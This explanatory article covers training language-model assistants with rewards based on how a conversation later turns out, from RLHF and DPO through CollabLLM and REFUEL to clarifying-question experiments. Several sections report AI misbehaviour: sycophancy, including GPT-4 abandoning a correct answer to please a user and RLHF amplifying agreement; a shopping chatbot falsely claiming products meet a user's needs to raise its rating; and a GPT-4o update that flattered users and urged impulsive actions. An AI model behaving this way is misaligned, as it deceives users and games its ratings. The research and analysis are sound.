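# Scoring a conversational turn by its downstream consequences for the dialogue

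## What an immediate rating misses

Developers train language-model assistants such as ChatGPT partly on ratings. The assistant writes a reply, a person or another model rates it, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The rating usually comes immediately, before anyone knows whether the user will have to come back and correct the reply, or will buy the wrong product because of it. Scoring a turn by its downstream consequences delays the rating so that it depends on what follows the reply.

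### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes it in three steps, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still presents as the canonical recipe. The researchers started with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text. First, about 40 hired contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine of the resulting assistant's replies to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Finally, the assistant wrote replies to new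 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm shifted the assistant towards replies with higher scores. An assistant trained this way is called a *policy*, meaning a rule that picks a reply given the conversation so far.

Turning rankings into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two candidate replies, and $r$ for the score:

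$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal scores mean a coin toss; a lead of 2 points means that people prefer the first reply about 88% of the time. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. The policy $\pi$ then has to maximise

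$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The second term penalises drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, because a reward model is accurate only for replies like those it was trained on. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so optimisation can move the model further from $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to increase the reward.

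Two algorithms do most of this work. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which goes back to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), runs online: the current policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's probabilities, with a clip that removes the incentive for a large change in any one update. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It takes pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best policy for the objective above has a known form:

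$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

(They use the letter $\beta$ for the inverse quantity.) This equation relates rewards to probabilities, so one can solve it for the reward the policy implies and fit the policy to the preferences directly. Both algorithms work with whatever scores or preferences the developer supplies, so a developer who wants to reward consequences can keep PPO or DPO and change only the score.

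The score usually covers one reply. Ouyang and colleagues described their set-up as a "bandit environment", which presents a prompt, takes one reply, returns one reward and ends the episode. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, reports that many methods still work this way and treat each prompt as independent of the others. The prompt may contain a long conversation, so the policy has access to the earlier turns, but nothing in $r(x,y)$ represents what comes next. A score computed from the reply and the conversation before it is an *immediate reward*. A *downstream reward* also scores a single reply, but it draws on what follows that reply, in the conversation or in the user's later decisions.

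A thoughtful judge giving an immediate rating considers consequences by predicting them, so the quality of the rating depends on that prediction. Someone who marks down bad medical advice, for example, does so because of what might happen to the patient. The InstructGPT team asked its contractors to flag potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The team also noted that the contractors had not written most of the prompts and could misread what the user had wanted.

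### Passive, misleading and sycophantic replies

Three kinds of bad reply can do well under such a rating.

A *passive* reply answers a vague request without clarifying it, guessing whatever is missing. For example, a user asks for help with an article about optimism, and the assistant returns a complete draft, having guessed the tone and the audience. A question about the intended audience would look less helpful than that draft. But if the guesses were wrong, the user has to explain and the assistant has to rewrite in later turns, which the judge of the first reply never sees. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) adds that high scores at every turn don't guarantee a good final result. For instance, an introduction and a conclusion can each read well alone and still not belong in the same article.

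A *misleading* reply gives the user a false picture of the facts, typically a rosier one. In an example from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a customer tells a shopping chatbot that they require 8K resolution. None of the three products has it, but the chatbot claims that two of them do. The customer cannot see the product data, so they have to rate the service by how good they expect the purchase to be. Since that expectation comes from the reply, the chatbot can raise its rating by raising the customer's hopes. A more careful customer would be harder to fool, but would still have to rely on the chatbot's description of the product.

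A *sycophantic* reply seeks the user's approval in a way that does not serve the user, most simply by agreeing with a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020. It correctly answered China. When the user objected without giving a reason, it apologised and changed its answer to India. People like being agreed with, and a judge who shares the mistaken belief or cannot check it has little reason to give such a reply a low rating.

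### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Of the three, sycophancy has the most detailed account of how ratings lead to the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues supplied the early evidence by having GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data in terms of 23 features, then testing which features predicted the human choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. However, no single feature shifted the odds of a reply being preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

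In a second test, the researchers used 266 common misconceptions and the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant of that year. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It favoured the correction much more often when the correction explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher in 45% of cases. The test was hard because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. When they optimised replies against the preference model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The assistant was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the ratings cannot be the only cause.

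That left open when optimisation makes matters worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) answer this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, starting from the formula for the best policy given earlier. Take a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with it. After optimisation that share changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

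where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing replies, $m_0$ is the same average over the correcting ones, and $Z$ is the average over all replies. Everything except the bracket $m_1 - m_0$ is positive, so the bracket alone decides the direction.

A made-up case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing reply scores 1 and every correcting reply scores 0. With $\beta = 1$ the optimised model agrees 54% of the time, and with $\beta = 3$ about 90% of the time. Strong optimisation can turn a modest, steady preference for agreement into a model that nearly always agrees, even though no judge asked for one.

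Under gentle optimisation, the condition for sycophancy to grow is that agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few extremely well-rated flattering replies can increase sycophancy even where corrections score better on average. The factor $p(1-p)$ also matters, because there is little sycophancy to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief.

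Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in scores to the people who supplied the preferences. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create the gap, and its sign matches that of the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing reply in those comparisons. They suggest that people may choose agreement because it feels kinder or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, they conjecture, ratings from the person who wrote the prompt should produce more sycophancy than ratings from strangers.

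To measure how often reward models favour agreement over correction, the researchers generated 128 replies to each of a set of factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. Half the replies were written under instructions to agree with the user and half under instructions to correct them. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The 30–40% figure is a poor guide to how often a deployed assistant will flatter, because the theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and the test replies were written under instructions to agree or correct. The finding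 about when sycophancy rises or falls is better supported, because the measured difference in scores predicted it.

A later rating will reduce sycophancy only if the judge learns something in the meantime that changes their choice between the agreeing reply and the correcting one. If the user never acts on the belief about rice and nobody in the conversation looks it up, a judge who waits will know no more about whether it is true.

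### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT has already gone wrong in this way. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

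OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The training it describes matches the recipe above. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the higher-rated kind becomes more likely. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

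OpenAI relied on similar evidence before release. In a trial with a small number of users, it looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

The case is only suggestive evidence about immediate ratings. OpenAI is the only source for the cause, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment and named several changes that may have combined. Neither post reports an experiment that isolates the thumbs data. The episode fits the conjecture about judges who wrote the prompt, because the person pressing the button is the person who asked. OpenAI proposed giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which moves the rating later but still measures whether the user is pleased.

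### Later turns and later decisions

Some long-term consequences of a reply appear later in the same conversation, such as when the user has to restate the request, the draft needs rewriting, or a misunderstanding from the second turn surfaces in the sixth. Others appear once the user has acted on the advice, perhaps after the conversation is over, such as when a product arrives without the resolution the customer needed. Passive replies mostly cause problems within the conversation, while misleading replies mostly cause harm after the user acts on them. Sycophancy can do either, depending on whether the user's false belief harms the rest of the conversation or a decision outside it.

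Each kind of consequence needs its own scoring method. For later turns, a developer can simulate how the conversation would continue after a reply and score the whole conversation, as Wu and colleagues do with CollabLLM. For later decisions, the developer can show the judge the outcome of the advice before asking for a rating, as Liang and colleagues do in their hindsight approach. Neither method can replace the other. If a simulated conversation ends with a delighted customer choosing a product, the dishonest chatbot will still score well unless someone checks the product against what the customer asked for. And a judge who learns only that the finished article was good can't know that the user needed nine attempts to get it.

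## The value of a reply as the expected result of the conversation

To score a reply by how the conversation turns out, a developer needs a score for a conversation that has not happened yet. One reply can lead to many conversations, depending on what the user types next and how the assistant follows up, so the natural quantity is an average over all of them. Wu and colleagues call theirs the *multiturn-aware reward*. Write $x$ for the conversation up to the user's latest message, $y$ for the reply, $g$ for the user's goal and $f$ for everything that comes afterwards:

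$$\mathrm{MR}(y \mid x, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid x, y)}\big[R(x, y, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the probability of each continuation after the assistant gives reply $y$, and $R$ scores a complete conversation. CollabLLM's $R$ combines task success with measures of length and engagement.

The older name for this quantity in reinforcement learning is the *action value*, or Q-value. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the total reward to expect from taking an action in some state and following a given policy from then on. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition to dialogue. The state is the transcript so far, the action is a whole reply, the user's next message produces the next state, and the only reward comes at the end of the conversation. The Q-value of a reply is then its expected final score,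 which is the multiturn-aware reward. Murphy also defines the *state value* $V(x)$, the average result when the policy picks the reply, and the *advantage* $Q(x,y) - V(x)$, which measures how much better a reply is than the policy's average reply.

Each simulated conversation has one particular user goal $g$. The assistant cannot see $g$, so it has to choose a reply that does well on average over the goals a user with this transcript might have.

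### Early dialogue rollouts

Researchers simulated the rest of a conversation well before ChatGPT. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Li, Monroe and colleagues wanted to stop chatbots from answering "I don't know", which fits almost any message and ends the exchange. They had two simulated agents talk to each other, for two turns at first and later for up to five. Each turn earned points for being easy to answer, adding something new and staying coherent. Training maximised the expected total over the simulated dialogue.

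*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term *dialogue rollouts*. Its system bargained over books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each side. For each message, the system generated 10 candidates, simulated five complete continuations of each, averaged the value of the resulting deals and sent the candidate with the highest average. Rollouts raised the system's average score from 5.4 to 7.3 out of 10 against a baseline that only imitated human negotiators, and from 4.7 to 5.2 against people. The system predicted its opponent's replies with the same model that the baseline ran on, which may explain why the gain was smaller against people.

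Bargaining ends in a score that is easy to measure. *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent* (2022) notes that earlier rollout methods had all used tasks with measurable goals like this, and proposes scoring simulated continuations of the dialogue with a learned estimate of how likely each is to reach the dialogue's goal.

### Rollouts and the window

Computing the expectation exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, so developers estimate it by sampling, which statisticians call Monte Carlo estimation. Starting from the same conversation and reply, a user simulator writes the next user message, the policy answers it, and the two carry on. After $n$ such rollouts, the estimate is the average score:

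$$\widehat{\mathrm{MR}}(y \mid x, g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x, y, f_i \mid g)$$

Running every rollout to the end of the conversation takes a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues stop after a window of at most $w$ further turns, where a turn is a user message and the reply to it. With $w = 0$, the score can depend only on the reply and the conversation before it, so it is again an immediate reward.

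A short window undervalues replies whose benefits come late. With $w = 2$, a question whose answer doesn't matter until five turns later gets no credit for it. Reinforcement learning methods often correct for this by adding a learned estimate of the remaining reward at the point where the simulation stops, as *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) describes. CollabLLM adds no such estimate and scores the shortened conversation as though it had ended there.

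Wu and colleagues used $w = 2$ and three rollouts per reward on all their tasks. Scoring one reply therefore takes up to six simulated user messages and six further assistant replies. To build training conversations, they scored several replies at each turn, kept the best and continued the conversation from it. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue, points out that branching again after every candidate would be impractical because the number of conversations would grow exponentially with depth.

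### A guess against a question

Looking ahead can reverse the ranking of two replies, as in this made-up example. A request has two equally likely meanings. The conversation scores 1 if the user ends up with the right result and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 if it needs an extra exchange. Reply 1 guesses the meaning. If the guess is wrong, the user corrects it, and the second attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. Reply 2 asks what the user meant, after which the assistant succeeds with probability 0.9.

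| | Immediate score | Possible final scores (probability) | Downstream value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1: guess | 0.5 | 1 (0.5), 0.9 (0.3), −0.1 (0.2) | 0.75 |
| Reply 2: ask | 0 | 0.9 (0.9), −0.1 (0.1) | 0.80 |

Guessing scores higher on immediate reward, because a question contains no answer and so scores zero. Downstream value reverses the order, with $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.1) = 0.75$ for guessing and $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.80$ for asking. A window of one turn is enough to show this.

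Small changes would erase this lead, though. The two replies would tie if the penalty for the extra exchange were 0.2, or if the assistant recovered from a wrong guess 70% of the time instead of 60%. The value of a reply therefore depends on how well the policy handles the turns after it. *RTPO* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, warns that a strong action can still end in a score of zero if a weak policy makes mistakes later, and that the zero is then wrongly attributed to the action.

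### How many rollouts it takes

The final scores in the table vary a lot around their averages. Their variances are 0.1825 for the guess and 0.09 for the question, so with $n$ rollouts per reply the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1825 + 0.09}{n}} \approx \frac{0.52}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This calculation samples the user's meaning again for each rollout. The values of the two replies differ by 0.05, and it takes about 436 rollouts of each reply for that difference to equal two standard errors. With three rollouts of each, the standard error is 0.30, six times the difference.

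Noise on this scale does not necessarily ruin training, since independent errors average out over many conversations. But they average out properly only if the algorithm uses the size of each score. DPO, in the standard form described earlier, uses only which of two replies scored higher.

In CollabLLM each training conversation has a single goal, so a guess is either right in all of its rollouts or wrong in all of them. A guess is worth 1 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, while asking is worth 0.8 in both cases. Asking is better on average, because it loses by 0.2 in half the cases and wins by 0.3 in the other half. But each reply wins half the comparisons, so even with perfect estimates DPO would learn no preference between them. With three rollouts per reply, the guess wins about 54% of comparisons and the question about 33%, with the rest tied, so DPO would learn to guess.

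Real differences between replies may be larger than in this example. In the coding conversations that Wu and colleagues generated, the preferred replies averaged a reward of 0.49 and the rejected ones 0.21, with standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.76. The gap between these averages probably exaggerates the true difference, because the researchers preferred whichever reply had the higher estimated reward, and some estimates were high by luck.

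### Learning from differences in future value

Gao and colleagues proposed a method, REFUEL, that keeps the size of the difference. It starts from the formula for the best policy in the previous section and replaces the immediate reward with the Q-value:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta Q(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how far one update can move the policy. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible reply. However, it is the same for every reply to $x$, so it cancels when one compares two replies $y$ and $y'$:

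$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)}\right] = Q(x,y) - Q(x,y')$$

The left side measures how much the update raises the probability of $y$ relative to $y'$. For the right side, REFUEL continues the conversation once from each reply and takes the difference in final scores. That difference is noisy but correct on average. Since least-squares regression fits the average of its targets, one continuation per reply is enough if there are many conversations. In the worked example, the regression would fit the average gap of 0.05 in favour of asking.

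In each round of training, the current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. The researchers generate two independent continuations of that transcript, score both with a reward model and fit the equation. They then generate new conversations with the updated policy, because a policy trained only on another model's transcripts might perform badly in its own conversations, a problem known as *covariate shift*.

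In the REFUEL experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model playing the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's replies with those of the same model before this training. The trained model's win rate rose from 55% at the first turn to 59% at the fifth, while the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate as an assistant fell from 70% to 55%.

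The comparison that best isolates the effect of looking ahead is between REFUEL and a version that used the same kind of regression on self-generated conversations but trained only the last reply. Over the five turns, REFUEL's win rate averaged 56.6% and the other version's averaged 54.2%. With 500 test conversations, the standard error of a single win rate is about 2 percentage points, so this is weak evidence for a small benefit. The test also used the same simulated user as the training.

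### Preferences between whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) drop the numerical score and ask a judge which of two complete conversations is better. They argue that a rater cannot tell whether the assistant should answer or ask for details without seeing how the user reacts and what the assistant does next.

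Their Q-value for a reply is the probability that the judge prefers the resulting conversation to one the current assistant has conducted from the beginning, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training aims for a *Nash equilibrium*, here a policy that no alternative beats more than half the time after accounting for the penalty.

They tested the method with one language model as a teacher and another as a student. One of their baselines resembles CollabLLM's reward. It takes two replies to the same turn, continues the conversation from each and compares the endings. They used these comparisons to train a reward model and then a policy. In head-to-head tests, this policy won only 48.5% of the time against one whose judge was asked to predict each reply's effect without seeing a continuation. A policy trained on preferences between whole conversations won 59% of the time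 against the baseline with continuations.

Shani and colleagues suggest that an estimate of a reply's value becomes biased as training changes the policy. The estimate is based on continuations generated with the old policy. CollabLLM's online variants address this by simulating continuations with the current policy, but its offline variants learn from a fixed set of conversations.

### Dividing the credit without extra rollouts

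Simulating several futures for every reply is costly, and other methods try to get turn-level credit from complete conversations alone.

The simplest way to estimate a reply's value is to copy the conversation's final score to every turn. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, generates a group of conversations from the same opening and gives every turn its conversation's score relative to the group average. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) observes that a useful question, a mistake and its later repair then all get the same credit. If every conversation in the group has the same result, no turn gets any credit. *EIBench* (2026) raises a similar problem in emotional dialogue, where one reply may calm the user and the next upset them. The copied score is still a valid single sample of each reply's value, so these errors average out over enough conversations. Comparing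 two replies takes fewer conversations when the rollouts start from a shared transcript, because everything before the replies is identical.

A *learned value function* predicts the final score from the transcript, and a developer can credit each reply with the change in that prediction. This takes little compute once the predictor works, but the predictor has to learn from the same noisy results. In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested PPO with a learned value function against an algorithm that simply copied the final score. PPO scored lower on medical consultations (54.8 against 61.2) and slightly higher on document writing (36.4 against 35.3).

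Their own method, ITPO, derives *implicit turn-wise rewards*. It trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, alongside the policy and compares it with a fixed reference model. The reward for reply $y_k$ at turn $k$ is

$$r_k = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\phi(y_k \mid x_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x_k)}$$

Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ until the sum of these rewards over the conversation predicts the final result. Each $r_k$ then estimates how much its reply changed the expected result, whereas a multiturn-aware reward estimates the whole expected result. A normalised version uses these estimates as weights to divide the actual final score among the turns.

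In simulated maths tutoring, the normalised version scored 29.3, against 21.8 for copying the final score. Accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 32.5%, and the rest of the gain came from using fewer words, which also raises the score. Splitting the final score among the turns at random scored 24.0, so finding the right turns explains much of the gain but probably not all. To check this more directly, Wang and colleagues asked three human experts to pick the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The normalised rewards matched 48 of the 64 choices, against 16 expected by chance.

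### Counting the future twice

Unlike ITPO's turn-wise rewards, action values cannot be added up over a conversation, because each one already estimates the final score. Adding them over $K$ turns counts that score about $K$ times. A conversation that reaches 0.8 in two turns would total about 1.6, while one that takes four turns to reach 0.6 would total about 2.4. An algorithm that maximised this sum would learn to prolong conversations. This mistake is easy to make because reinforcement-learning algorithms normally add up the rewards from later steps.

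To avoid it, one can treat each reply as its own one-step problem, as DPO does when it compares two replies to the same transcript. The alternative is to reward changes in value. Let $V_k$ be the expected final score after the user's $k$-th message, and let $V_{K+1}$ be the actual final score $R$. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (V_{k+1} - V_k) = R - V_1$$

The intermediate values cancel, so the final score counts only once. Li and colleagues could safely add up their rewards because each measured a quality of a single turn.

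### Whether the reward measures a causal effect

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues argue that their reward captures the causal effect of a reply, whereas earlier multi-turn methods learn only correlations between replies and results.

The claim about the reward holds within the simulation. The developer fixes the conversation so far, the user's goal, the user simulator, the policy for later turns and the scoring rule, then changes only the reply. Any difference in expected score must then come from the reply, as in a randomised experiment. The comparison measures an average effect. Each rollout samples the user's behaviour afresh, so the comparison does not show what would have happened in one particular conversation if the assistant had replied differently.

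The formal argument is weaker. It invokes *front-door adjustment*, a technique for observational data in which a hidden factor may influence both the action and the result. The technique relies on measuring an intermediate step through which the action has its effect. A developer who sets the reply directly has no hidden factor to adjust for, and the appendix's formula contains no intermediate step. The printed formula also conditions on the conversation only up to the user's message, although the definition in the main text includes the reply. Without the reply, the formula gives the state value, which is the same for every candidate reply.

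The contrast with earlier methods does not hold either. REFUEL, which the appendix lists among the correlational methods, also returns to one transcript, tries two replies and compares the simulated conversations that follow. Even copying the final score to every turn can recover a causal effect if the current policy generates the conversations. The policy's choice of reply depends only on the transcript and random sampling, so once the transcript is fixed, no hidden trait of the user can influence that choice. The approaches differ mainly in how many conversations they need.

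The effect also depends on which model writes the later turns. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the assistant to generate the offline training data, then trained the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on that data. Those rewards measure how well a reply works when GPT-4o writes the assistant's later turns. If the smaller model in the worked example succeeded only 80% of the time after asking, and everything else stayed the same, asking would be worth 0.70 and guessing would be the better reply. The online variants remove this mismatch by having the model in training write its own later turns. In both cases GPT-4o-mini plays the user, so the measured effect applies to people only to the extent that they would respond the same way.

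## Training assistants to ask before they answer

Clarifying questions are a natural test case for downstream rewards because their benefit appears only in later turns. The first experiments dealt with short factual questions, and CollabLLM later applied the same idea to longer work on documents, code and maths.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judged a reply by the exchange that follows it. Their opening example is a question about football, which means different sports to different people. GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning and answered. The researchers suspected that training on ratings of single replies had encouraged answering without asking.

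They proposed *double-turn preferences* instead. The assistant writes several candidate questions and a direct answer. Each annotator responds to every question according to what they meant, then checks whether the assistant's final answer is the one they wanted. The preferred reply is the one that gives the most annotators the right answer. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

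The researchers designed this scheme for human annotators but used simulated ones. They took Google search queries that several people had already answered, and treated each distinct answer as representing a separate user. A language model wrote that user's response to the clarifying question, and a program compared the assistant's final answer with the user's. In the tests, GPT-4 simulated the user, so the assistant could not benefit from the quirks of the simulator used in training.

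The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 is high only when most of the assistant's answers are right and cover most of the answers users wanted. The models in the last three columns always ask before they answer.

| Base model | Answers directly | Asks, trained by imitation | Asks, immediate reward model | Asks, double-turn preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
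| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn preferences beat the immediate reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Looking ahead may not explain the whole gain, because the double-turn score also used the correct answers, which the general-purpose reward model behind the immediate scores did not have. A perfectly matched comparison is hard to construct, since an immediate score based on the correct answer would be zero for every clarifying question.

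Scores also rose on questions with only one accepted answer, from 31.0 to 38.3 for Llama 2, even though these questions left little to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help in general. The gain may instead have come from hints by the simulated user, which knew the answer. The researchers threw out responses that contained the answer, but the remaining responses could still have narrowed it down.

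Teaching a model when to ask worked less well. A Llama 2 model that could either ask or answer chose to answer 44% of the time. It scored 24.3, against 23.4 for choosing at random at the same rate. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% for random choice. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly.

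### The parts of CollabLLM's reward

CollabLLM's multiturn-aware reward, defined in the previous section, averages the scores of simulated conversations. Wu and colleagues calculate the score of each conversation as

$$R = S - \min(\lambda N,\, 1) + I$$

where $S$ is the task score, $N$ is the length of the conversation in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $I$ is an interactivity score from 0 to 1.

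The *task score* compares the final product with a reference. For documents, it is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the draft shares with a published article the simulated user wants to reproduce. For code, it is whether the program passes its tests, and for maths, whether a language-model judge accepts the final answer.

The *token penalty* covers what the user has to read and write. Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and maths. At the higher setting, the penalty reaches its cap of 1 at 2,000 tokens, and further tokens don't increase it. The original model's maths conversations averaged 3,400 tokens of assistant text alone, so the penalty gave the model little incentive to shorten the longest ones.

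Another language-model judge assigns the *interactivity score*. The rubric in the paper's appendix gives the highest mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and the lowest to one that asks few. The reward therefore favours questions both through the better results they lead to and through this score. The appendix also contains a system prompt that instructs the assistant to ask for clarification whenever a message is unclear.

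With this rubric, interactivity can easily outweigh the task score. On the document task, the CollabLLM model with the highest interactivity scored 0.018 higher in BLEU and 0.30 higher in interactivity than a baseline that was only prompted to ask questions, and its replies were slightly shorter. Interactivity accounts for about 90% of the resulting gain in reward.

### The simulated user and the four models

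GPT-4o-mini plays the user. For documents, its prompt contains the finished article and instructions to act like a person who wants to save effort. The model is supposed to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes, mention personal preferences and end the chat once it is satisfied or the assistant clearly can't help. Before each message, it notes what the assistant has produced so far and what is still missing. This simulated user can almost always answer the assistant's questions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines whether a different simulator would teach the same behaviour.

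Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They first generated 500 conversations of about five turns for each task and scored several candidate replies at every turn.

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring replies.
- *Offline DPO* trains it on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies from the same conversations.
- *PPO* starts from the SFT model and continues with replies that the model writes during training.
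- *Online DPO* does the same, starting from the offline DPO model.

The baselines were the original model and the same model with a long prompt that encouraged questions and suggestions.

### Results on documents, code and maths

All scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100. "Int." is the interactivity score, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned in the tests.

| Model | Document BLEU | Int. | Code pass rate | Int. | Maths accuracy | Int. |
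|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 46.0 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 44.0 |
| Prompted | 35.0 | 62.0 | 11.0 | 33.7 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 68.0 | 11.7 | 42.0 | 13.5 | 58.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 52.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 82.0 | 12.3 | 46.7 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92.0 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 60.0 |

The paper's headline result is an 18.5% improvement in task performance, the average of online DPO's relative gains over the prompted model, which were 5% for documents, 18% for code and 32% for maths. In absolute terms, the gains were 1.8 BLEU points for documents, 2 points in pass rate for code (11.0 to 13.0) and 4 points in accuracy for maths (12.5 to 16.5). The maths gain looks large in relative terms because the starting accuracy was low.

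The maths test used 200 problems, so a 4-point gain is a difference of eight problems. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points. The code test used 600 problems, and the gain was 2 points with a standard error of about 1.9. Neither gain is convincing alone. The evidence is stronger because all four trained models beat the prompted one on all three tasks, though they shared test problems and much of their training data.

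The headline 46.3% average rise in interactivity is much larger, but interactivity was part of the reward, so the rise mainly shows that training achieved its aim and is weak evidence that users were better off. The average is also slightly too high because, for maths, Wu and colleagues measured the gain from the original model's score of 44 instead of the prompted model's 46. Correcting this lowers the average to about 44%.

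Online DPO also reduced the assistant's text per conversation compared with the prompted model, from 2,900 to 2,370 tokens in maths and from 1,510 to 1,310 in code. The reward included length too, but this result is harder to dismiss because the models wrote less even while asking more questions.

### Looking ahead compared with immediate rewards

These results do not separate the effect of looking ahead from the effect of rewarding interactivity, so Wu and colleagues trained more models on the document task with six different rewards. Three were immediate: a judge's rating of how helpful the reply was, the task score alone, and the full formula without simulating further turns. The other three used the full formula with windows of one, two and three turns.

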